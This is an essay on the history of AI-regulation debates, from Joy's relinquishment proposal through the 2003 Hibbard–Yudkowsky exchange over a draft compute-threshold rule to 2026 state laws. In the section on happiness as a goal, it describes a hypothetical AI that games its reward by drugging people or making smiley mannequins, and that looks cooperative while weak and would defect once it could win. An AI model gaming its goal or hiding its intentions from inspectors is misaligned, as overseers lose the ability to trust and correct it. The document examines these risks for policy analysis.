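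Joy did not think this would be easy. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear weapons work under an international agency, had failed at the United Nations. He took hope from biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally and a treaty banned in 1972. Nuclear technology's civil and military uses had been fairly separate, and radioactivity had made tests easy to detect. The new technologies, however, were largely commercial, so Joy expected inspectors to need unprecedented access to companies, online as well as in person. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

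Yudkowsky objected to Joy's "we" because humanity was not united enough to make such a decision. If it were, he wrote, it could end world hunger a lot more easily. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Growing computing power would meanwhile allow AI to be built by countries that refused to comply, then by factions, then by "a lone hacker in a basement", until it could arise by pure accident. Unlike a policy against cloning, which can succeed by keeping cloning rare, he argued, a policy against AI fails as soon as anyone builds one.

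He also thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban, because it would push AI projects out of public view, stop researchers from sharing work on Friendliness, and give the lead to countries or groups less likely to care about it.

The premise about government, that there is no "we", is partly right. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, so Joy's best precedent is weaker than he suggested. But Yudkowsky asked for too much when he wrote that he would first like to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, many fewer than could have built them. Katja Grace, an AI-risk researcher, later listed other technologies that societies have held back. Restraint that lasts only several decades can still be useful.

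Yudkowsky was right that computers would keep improving, but so far he has been wrong about who would benefit. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from companies with huge data centres full of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a project in someone's basement. But better methods and cheaper chips eventually let smaller groups build systems of any given ability, so limits on computing power probably only delay the danger.

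Yudkowsky saw little value in delaying AI. He thought more computing power would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so delay seemed to help only careless developers. But he also expected the theory of Friendliness to improve with experience, so delay would help if researchers could keep working on the theory during a ban on building AI. He assumed they couldn't, because people who feared AI would condemn Friendly projects along with the rest.

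Yudkowsky did not estimate how much worse a failed ban would make things, though this matters a great deal. He gave an example to show that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable will choose badly. Such a person might reject a certain 20% risk in favor of a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk and a 5% chance of facing none. That is a terrible choice, because its total risk is 85.5%. If, using his numbers, AI carries a 20% risk without a ban, a successful ban removes the risk, and a failed one raises it to 90%, then a ban is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 78%. If a failed ban raises the risk only to 30%, a chance above one in three is enough, so someone could agree with Yudkowsky that a ban would probably fail and still want to attempt it.

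Joy's essay also drew a reply that applies to Yudkowsky. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) complained that technological prophets have tunnel vision, because they leave out the social context that shapes a technology, so its path seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky's progression from rogue nation to lone hacker to accident is a forecast of this kind, in which computers improve and nobody intervenes.

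### Selective support

"Selective support" was the institute's own strategy. It had started a Friendly AI project, it tried to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness, and it spread the theory as widely as it could. Yudkowsky thought the best way to influence the order in which technologies arrive was almost always to accelerate the one you prefer. He argued that even a few supporters could make some progress this way, and more supporters could make more, while a campaign for a law brings no benefits until it has enough political power to pass one.

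For a charity as small as the Singularity Institute, this was a sensible reason to begin with research. It does not show that regulation would do harm, and it becomes weaker as a group gains money and allies. Losing campaigns can also be more useful than this reasoning implies, since a failed bill can still teach legislators about a subject. Selective support is risky too, because convincing the world that AI will be enormously powerful may attract people who want the power and disregard Friendliness.

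### Doubts about competence and objections to power

Most of Yudkowsky's objections were practical, but one was ethical. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process, and stops working as soon as somebody else tries to say the same thing. He gave this objection one short paragraph, and even it was partly practical.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), another transhumanist reply to Joy, by a philosopher at Extropy Institute, put far more weight on ethics. It called relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". Much like Yudkowsky, it argued that six billion people would never agree to relinquishment and that partial relinquishment would disarm the responsible. Its ethical objections were that Joy had joined a long line of theocrats and autocrats who attacked the pursuit of knowledge, that enforcing his plan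 would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia, and that billions of people would go on suffering from diseases the technologies might cure. It added that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because mere survival was not enough.

Someone who doubts that officials are competent should change their mind if the officials prove competent. Yudkowsky allowed that Congress might conceivably gain an excellent grasp of the theory, but wrote that he would like to see this happen before making plans that relied on it. The philosopher at the Extropy Institute would presumably have disliked an expert regulator even more than a clumsy one, because an expert regulator's bans would be effective.

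Yudkowsky does not seem to have objected to great power as such. In the same work he described a "Sysop Scenario", in which a Friendly superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but the system would refuse if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house. No government has ever had that much power. A libertarian might accept the arrangement because it interferes so little, but it requires enormous trust in whoever designs the machine. Yudkowsky's objection to regulation seems to have been mainly about competence, since he was willing to consider giving a well-designed AI control of the solar system but not to let Congress write guidelines for programmers.

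People could share the community's hopes for technology without accepting either objection. Hughes, a leading "democratic transhumanist", wanted people to have the new technologies and gave public institutions a central part in regulating their risks. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, he proposed government ownership of dangerous AI. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) noted that Joy had introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades.

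### A treaty that would be hard to enforce

The institute's later statement on treaties was much milder. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) replied to Joy's call for global restrictions that well-designed AI could bring equally enormous benefits, including an end to diseases. They wrote that the hope of these benefits and the competitive advantages of having AI would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce", and that the institute therefore mainly promoted Friendly AI.

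In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment implausible to the point of impossibility. Nine years later he and his co-authors called a treaty difficult and blamed incentives rather than foolish lawmakers. This argument is more careful, but it does not support their conclusion. Friendly AI was difficult too, and they would have had to compare the two. The incentives that would tempt countries to break a treaty would also tempt a careless team to race past a careful one, so they also threatened the institute's own plan.

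Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that society as a whole ultimately has to navigate major technological risks. They did not ask any state to cooperate, but the research they wanted to encourage included methods for international cooperation on AI and for avoiding an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

### The 2013 debate about elites

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the most powerful decision-makers would handle human-level AI well without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. His "elites" included business leaders as well as politicians, so his doubt extended beyond the state.

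Muehlhauser made an argument for hope, basing its structure on one from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 statement. He argued that AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous, because performance in fields such as speech and vision mostly improves smoothly. Elites who see the signals will probably take safety measures, as they did with asteroids. Those measures will probably work, partly because leaders can identify good experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, and partly because early AIs may help make later ones safe.

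This answers Yudkowsky's question about committees, since a government would not need to solve Friendliness if it could recognise the people who might. But Muehlhauser was not very reassured, because he put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10%, thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to fall short. He also complained that otherwise smart people say unreasonable things about AI safety, which is a reason to doubt elites but also to doubt the 2001 bet that the brightest researchers would take care of Friendliness.

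Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, was much more hopeful. He pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war, although more than 10,000 existed. He thought the most powerful people tended to be the most rational, and increasingly so, and that politicians' advisers would eventually hear about AI risk from scientists. Others replied that the Cold War had come close to disaster several times, that gaining power is a different skill from judging AI well, and that politicians gain a lot from sincerely believing the stupid things they have to say.

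Commenters also disagreed about whether self-interest would make leaders careful. One argument was that leaders might be more careful about AI than about climate change because AI could kill them personally. But one commenter had argued at MIRI that people don't automatically change their behaviour when they learn that something might kill them. As that conversation ended, one colleague went to ask another how he had decided to ride motorcycles.

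Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent contributor to LessWrong, had a better reason for pessimism. He argued that rewards, punishments, trade and laws may control AIs that are no cleverer than people but fail on much cleverer ones. Years of success with weaker systems would give elites a false sense of security. By the time they saw the need for another method, it would be too late to solve the philosophical problems involved, even with a project the size of the Manhattan Project. Anyone who learns from experience could make this mistake, including a private research team, so the argument is mostly about the technology and doesn't require officials to be stupid or corrupt.

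In a follow-up that month, *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser answered "probably not" and collected other people's answers. The economist James Miller feared a race between the American and Chinese militaries, in which each side would hurry even though both knew that haste might destroy the world. Robin Hanson found Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, was more hopeful. She reasoned that nobody benefits if a runaway AI kills everyone, so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together.

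A reader of the follow-up quoted Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, who found the politicians he met thoughtful and well-meaning but thought they spent 90% of their effort on beating the other party. The reader asked which issues governments handle most intelligently, and how AI could become one of them. One suggestion was a boring department staffed with people who had technical doctorates. Asking which issues governments handle well seems more useful than asking whether elites are competent in general, because government includes groups as different as weather forecasters and members of Congress.

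For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Sinick checked whether past events shared six features with the invention of human-level AI, including unpredictable timing, little previous experience and a hard problem of global coordination. Climate change was a poor match, because most of the expected harm would fall on poor people rather than policy-makers. So was smallpox, which had been killing people for millennia before anyone tried to eradicate it. Solar storms that damage power grids were too small a danger. Sinick estimated that even the highest figure for expected losses, $30 billion a year, came to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost about $13 trillion in the United States alone.

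The financial crisis was the closest match to AI risk that Sinick examined in any detail. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many with power, who still failed to prevent it. Officials had dismissed Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would cope with AI. He also looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, in which leaders made many poor decisions, and at the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, on which leaders may have acted surprisingly fast.

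MIRI warned that it could not draw confident conclusions from so few cases, and Sinick's account of the financial crisis came from a single book. Still, MIRI did try to check the belief, twelve years after Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and it found only a small reason for concern.

### Civilizational inadequacy

Yudkowsky turned his distrust of institutions into a general theory in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* says one of the book's questions is why civilisation neglects "low-hanging fruit". Civilizational inadequacy is the view that existing institutions predictably fail at important tasks, including tasks that people are able to do.

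Yudkowsky sorted the causes into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision are not the people who benefit from it. Sometimes the people who know something cannot convince those who need to know it. Most importantly, a system can get stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, even though everyone would gain if they all changed together. For example, academics who would like to do risky long-term research still have to publish quickly or lose their jobs.

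The theory explains how intelligent, decent people can produce terrible results, but it doesn't favour private action over government. AI companies can get stuck in a bad equilibrium too, if each would prefer to go slowly but fears that its rivals won't. A law is one of the standard remedies, because it can change everyone's incentives at once. The legislature may itself be too stuck to pass the law, but that may depend on the legislature and the law.

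In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky warned against applying the idea lazily. He discussed American babies who died of liver damage while a safer intravenous food, Omegaven, was illegal to sell across state lines. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven in Boston, so a cynic would be wrong to conclude that parents don't really care about their babies. Yudkowsky wrote that people who look for inadequacy will find it everywhere, whether or not it is there. He advised examining each institution separately and checking the results, which rules out a blanket belief that governments fail.

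Yudkowsky also observed that identifying the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than becoming an expert. In 2001 he had doubted that a committee that couldn't build an AI could make one Friendly. By his later argument, the committee might only have to pick the right side in a dispute among people who could. That can still be very hard, and he thought many people do it badly.

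Yudkowsky's main example of picking the right side was Japan. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he called the Japanese central bank's monetary policy "utterly deranged" because the bank was not creating enough money. He had taken this view from economist bloggers, chiefly Scott Sumner. In 2013 a new governor, under pressure from the newly elected prime minister, Shinzo Abe, began creating much more money. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%.

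Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Apart from the worldwide recession that followed the financial crisis, Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. The Bank of Japan did not achieve lasting inflation of 2%, its stated target, until at least 2022. Barnett did not think printing more money was a mistake. But Yudkowsky had repeatedly used the case as evidence that he could know better than the experts, and it doesn't support that claim. It may not be evidence either way, since the bank might never have done enough to test his view.

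If Yudkowsky was right about the Bank of Japan, the example counts against the view that politics is hopeless. Economists outside the bank had criticised it, and Abe took up their cause in his election campaign. After he won, he put pressure on the bank, and it changed course.

### Lessons from COVID-19

MIRI had listed pandemics among the cases to study later, and COVID-19 became a large one in 2020. Members of the community were scathing about how governments handled it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who posted long weekly reports on the pandemic, attacked American health agencies for delaying tests and vaccines. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic with AI in 2020. People had hoped that if AI advanced gradually, societies would learn from early problems, notice the warning signs and agree on what to do. Many governments had done all of this badly with the virus,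 which made her less hopeful about AI.

The slow reaction in early 2020 supports the doubters, because the warnings were public and leaders had every reason to heed them. Mowshowitz's complaint about tests and vaccines supports their case less. He was angry that agencies kept useful products from people for too long, but someone who fears that companies will release powerful AI too early may want an agency that is reluctant to approve things. Such an agency would also delay useful AI, which would have mattered a great deal to transhumanists. The American government did act early on vaccines, paying for them before anyone knew whether they would work, and people began receiving them before the end of the year.

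## The 2003 dispute over whether any AI regulation could work

In May 2003 Yudkowsky had to defend his views on regulation against Bill Hibbard, who also thought that badly designed AI would be a disaster. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had written a book about super-intelligent machines. On 9 May he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to SL4 and another mailing list about AI. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) The two men argued for three weeks, and by the end Hibbard had drafted a regulation that included a specific number. Yudkowsky said he had never heard anyone propose a specific regulation before.

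### Who would own the AIs

Hibbard disputed the bet in Yudkowsky's 2001 policy chapter that the brightest researchers would run the leading projects and take care of safety, because he did not expect researchers to be in charge. He thought individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want AI to serve everyone, but wealthy organisations would read the published work and buy what was unpublished. A government might seize the work and stop the researchers from publishing, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The corporations and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' goals, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments.

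Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make such owners protect everybody else's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development, and compared his proposed rules to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. His technical complaints were also political. He argued that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them rigorously, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself and build whatever it liked.

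Hibbard was right about ownership. The companies that came to lead AI in the 2020s spend many billions of dollars on computers, more than any small charity could. His expectation about goals is harder to judge. Those companies build AI to make money, but they mostly train it to be useful to customers, which is different from training it to value profit.

### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it fair and representative ones, so there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone who tried to build an AI that served only a company or an army had, in his view, not understood the problem and would lose control of the AI. He therefore described people who quarrelled about an AI's values as "fighting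 over who gets to commit suicide".

He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because people who did not understand intelligence might use them to produce it by brute force. He could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He saw "not a chance" of enforcing Friendliness on a developer who opposed it.

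Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. Hibbard answered each on 11 May and denied holding several.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same methods. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but nobody will keep the essential ones secret from powerful organisations. |
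| There will be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. AIs will enter society a bit at a time. | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed how to train young AIs and how AI would evolve. |
| Giving an AI any morality one likes is easy and reliable. | He never said that building a safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect them to do this for nuclear plants. It will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
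| Officials can understand the design choices on which developers' interests conflict with society's, and those conflicts matter more than the developers' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill lots of people. |

Most of the list concerns AI, not government. Yudkowsky wrote that his worry was about AIs that "go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. He was not worried about programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, and if officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". So he could have thought much better of Congress and still rejected Hibbard's proposal, because he expected a different kind of AI from the one Hibbard had in mind.

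So far, AI has developed more in the way Yudkowsky rejected than in the way he expected. Several companies have similar methods, more computing power has generally produced more capable systems, and those systems have entered society over years. But a hard takeoff could still happen. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, lists full automation of AI research, "potentially causing an intelligence explosion", among the things the state still has to prepare for. Yudkowsky was right that making an AI moral is hard and that an inspector can't tell from an AI's design whether it is moral.

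Yudkowsky was less convincing about conflicts of interest. Being able to give an AI a fair set of values does not mean that someone would do so. He found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for something "so small and mean", which again relied on brilliant people having good character. Hibbard expressed the opposite fear in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with the Singularity Institute's director. He worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately knew the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

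### When to regulate

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who took part in the thread, thought the main disagreement was over the speed of takeoff. In his view, government regulation and careful peer review might matter if AI approached gradually, but they offered much less if one radical insight set off a hard takeoff. He expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

Hibbard accepted this on 26 May and gave his own forecast. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because researchers had made no real progress on connecting words such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He expected the singularity to take years or decades more, since even a very intelligent machine would need a lot of experience to acquire good judgement. He predicted that the public would notice, and that people whom science fiction had prepared for dangerous AI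 would be frightened. Politicians would get excited, and governments would regulate AI as they had regulated nuclear power.

Until then, he wrote, regulation would be "counter-productive". So the thread's leading advocate of regulation did not want a law in 2003 either. He wanted a public movement first, then legislation once machines showed real intelligence.

Hibbard added that if the singularity came too quickly for governments to react, nobody need worry about regulation, because it would be too late. He conceded too much, because although a legislature can't respond during a takeoff that lasts days, rules already in force could still limit who is allowed to run a dangerous project. A belief in hard takeoff is therefore a reason to legislate early. It is a much stronger objection to Hibbard's plan to wait for frightening machines than to regulation itself.

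Hibbard also answered several standard objections. Yudkowsky and others doubted that officials could understand an AI design. Hibbard replied that government employees included people like those who had worked on the Manhattan Project, and that designers should have to prove to regulators that their designs were safe. Others thought regulation would only slow down the honest projects. He answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while cooperating projects could draw on enormous resources. The American government was spending about $2.3 trillion a year, and he could easily imagine a federal project for safe AI on that scale. He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem" and had no good answer beyond hoping that democracies would stay richer and build AI first.

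### The challenge and the draft rule

On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged advocates of AI regulation: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The rule also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every advocate so far had failed to meet this challenge. The demand was fair, since it is easy to call for "regulation" without saying what the law would require.

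Hibbard answered on 29 May with a draft rule. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and expected professionals to improve the draft. The rule applied to any machine that "learns", meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, the thing it was built to seek. Experts on human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the value.

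He guessed from various experts' opinions that *N* should be about 10<sup>15</sup>, or a million billion. He wanted it high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to exclude machines much more intelligent than people. Harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for an exemption and accept inspections, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

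He offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit, though contractors could take part and several designs could compete. The milder version also allowed licensed private projects. Inspectors would work inside these projects' design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the machine complied. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

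To catch illegal projects, Hibbard proposed starting with chip factories, since only a few factories made the chips used everywhere. Manufacturers would build a mechanism into every chip above a thousandth, or perhaps a ten-thousandth, of *N*. It would detect when many such chips were working together on one problem and shut them down unless the site had an inspection certificate. He took the idea from a scheme he opposed, which would have built copyright protection into chips. A government could also ban open sales of chips that powerful and restrict them to inspected computing centres. Police could recruit informers, since a large project needs many people and some of them will feud or take bribes. Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

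He then listed what might upset the plan. Some new technology might let anyone with $100 million build a computer that performs 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. An AI project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein might spend four truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and a team of designers. The last example was a joke, but the rule did have this gap. A PlayStation 2 ran at roughly 6 billion operations per second, far too slow to fall under the controls on individual chips, but a million of them had about six times the computing power that Hibbard wanted to forbid.

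The draft met most of Yudkowsky's challenge. It defined what it covered, specified who would check and how, and put the inspectors where evidence was easiest to find. But Yudkowsky had also asked for a rule that would make a safe outcome more likely, and the goal Hibbard wanted to require would probably have made one less likely.

### The trouble with happiness

Yudkowsky objected, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply of 30 May, that the machine could satisfy this goal without making anyone's life better. It could give people a drug that kept them blissful, or manufacture enormous numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces if the recognition program counted those as happy. Worse, the design would appear to work while the AI was too weak to replace people, or while it calculated that it would lose if it tried. The inspectors in Hibbard's scheme would presumably see a machine that worked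 hard to please people, and certify it.

Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent machine would chase immediate rewards in this way, and that an intelligent one would build a model of the world in which human happiness went with a loving family, good health, freedom and a meaningful job. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard presumably also cared about his wife herself, while a machine built to his rule would seek whatever the recognition program scored as happiness. Such a machine could understand that people hate being drugged and still have no reason to stop drugging them.

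In 2006 Hibbard replied more sharply, in a passage that *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes. He complained that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answers more fully in *Magical Categories*, where he tells a story, which he warns may not be true, about researchers who trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program passed their tests but failed at the Pentagon, because the tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds.

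Training an AI on pictures of smiles and frowns has the same weakness. If none of the pictures shows a microscopic smiley face, the examples fit the concept "smile or microscopic smiley face" as well as they fit "smile". A superintelligence could easily tell a smile from a microscopic smiley face, but whether it counts both as smiles depends on how it generalises from its examples. The self-improving machine I. J. Good described would not correct this mistake, because it would not consider it a mistake.

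Hibbard later gave up the goal for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that an AI built to give people long-term satisfaction would get the most reward by making people easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot.

If Congress had enacted the draft in 2003, it would have required every powerful learning machine in America to have a goal that the law's drafter rejected nine years later. This is very close to what Yudkowsky warned against in 2001, laws that favour one theory of Friendliness. It is a strong argument against writing an AI's goals into a statute. The argument does not apply to the rest of the draft, because a government can license projects, inspect computing centres and control chips without choosing an AI's goals.

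Yudkowsky also remarked that if he were given to passing regulations, "which I'm not", he would prohibit Hibbard's design. He was needling Hibbard, but a ban on one dangerous design is a regulation, and he evidently thought this one would make people safer.

### Congress or the institute

By the end of May the argument had become partly about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy has "known bugs" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He thought Hibbard had just demonstrated one of the bugs, and that people with "the holy indignation of the voters" behind them would not be humble enough to survive the singularity. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. He later added to his critique that the institute's contempt for the general public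 reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky's complaint about humility is reasonable, but he applied it unevenly. Hibbard had no legal experience and drafted his rule in three days, around a goal he had first proposed in 2001. But a legislature might have heard from critics like Yudkowsky before it voted, while a small group that intends to build the AI itself has fewer people to tell it that it is wrong.

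Hibbard continued the argument in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006). He objected that none of the speakers at that year's summit seemed likely to advocate regulation, and asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, who spoke the following year. He also sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and let it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's design except through government. It was a good question, because a design that only the institute follows offers no protection against projects that ignore it.

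The 2012 dialogue was friendlier. Muehlhauser granted that the political problem was very hard, perhaps as hard as the technical one, but doubted that the public could make wise decisions even if educated. Hibbard pointed to the successes of the environmental, civil rights and arms control movements, and suggested building a movement around privacy and job losses. Yet Hibbard thought it impossible to slow AI down, while Muehlhauser thought it might be possible, either by persuading a few key researchers or by getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared the latter might start an arms race.

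### From 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>

A compute threshold is a legal line drawn by computing power, above which AI developers owe duties or need permission. Hibbard's was an early one, and his number aged very badly. Later American rules use a total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counted over the whole training of a model, while his limit was a speed. To compare them, divide the total by the speed:

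10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second = 10<sup>11</sup> seconds

A machine at Hibbard's limit would need about 3,200 years to train one model that reached the later threshold. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 12,000 times that computing speed.

A single modern chip also reaches roughly the level where Hibbard thought a machine might need a government licence. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Hibbard had expected chip technology to reach its limit at around 10<sup>12</sup>, so he was picturing a cluster of a thousand of the fastest chips he expected to exist. His stricter controls, which began at 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second for a single chip, would today cover games consoles and many phones.

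His choice to control computing power has held up much better. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and in 2023 Yudkowsky himself called for limits on computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI, from the same year, set a speed threshold much like Hibbard's, requiring companies to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 100,000 times Hibbard's figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

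Inspectors can check whether a computing centre exceeds a limit on speed before anyone trains a model there, but they cannot tell from its speed what the owner will do with it. A limit on the total computation used in training applies to a particular model, and officials usually have to learn that total from the developer.

### Compute thresholds in law

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on the most capable AI models by late 2026. The laws mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that all three use the 10<sup>26</sup> line. California's law applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and New York adopted California's wording in March 2026. Developers whose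 models cross the line have disclosure duties, but none of the laws specifies what goals a developer should give its AI.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act.

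The United States has no federal statute with such a threshold. A bipartisan House draft would adopt 10<sup>26</sup> nationally and override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have considered going further, with a draft that would let the government stop a model's release and would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may already challenge some state laws under an existing executive order.

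Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for these definitions. No model on the market had crossed 10<sup>26</sup> when Biden's order introduced the figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above that figure by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

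A fixed threshold for training computation can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and they can train a small model to imitate a large one for a fraction of the cost. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong member called this really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power, since unmonitored computers might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

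If the threshold were raised, the law would cover fewer harmless models, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones. Regulators could instead define the category by what a model can do, as Maldonado recommends, but they would then need reliable tests of dangerous abilities. Hibbard had anticipated the problem when he imagined an AI project that needed only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. If methods ever improved that much, no threshold could separate a dangerous project from an ordinary computer, and inspecting large computing centres would no longer be enough.

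## The expectation that a small technical team would decide the outcome

Yudkowsky thought methods could improve enough for a powerful AI to run on ordinary hardware. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his predictions, he estimated in a debate that began in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. If so, a few talented people might build the most powerful machine in the world on equipment that no inspector would notice. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) calls this old scenario a "brain in a box in a basement".

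In a chapter on AI for the academic book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky explained why he favoured a small team.

### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy can fail catastrophically if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.

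He called unanimous strategies unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, he wrote, if you have decades. Somebody has to start a movement, turn it into a recognised force in public policy and then defeat the opposing factions. This takes luck as well as effort, and history books make it look easier than it is because they leave out most of the movements that failed. He told readers not to bother unless they were willing to devote their entire lives to it, and said that even one person's lifetime of work would not be enough.

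Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. He admitted that raising a hundred million dollars is not easy and that global political change is not impossible, but he considered the money "vastly easier" to get.

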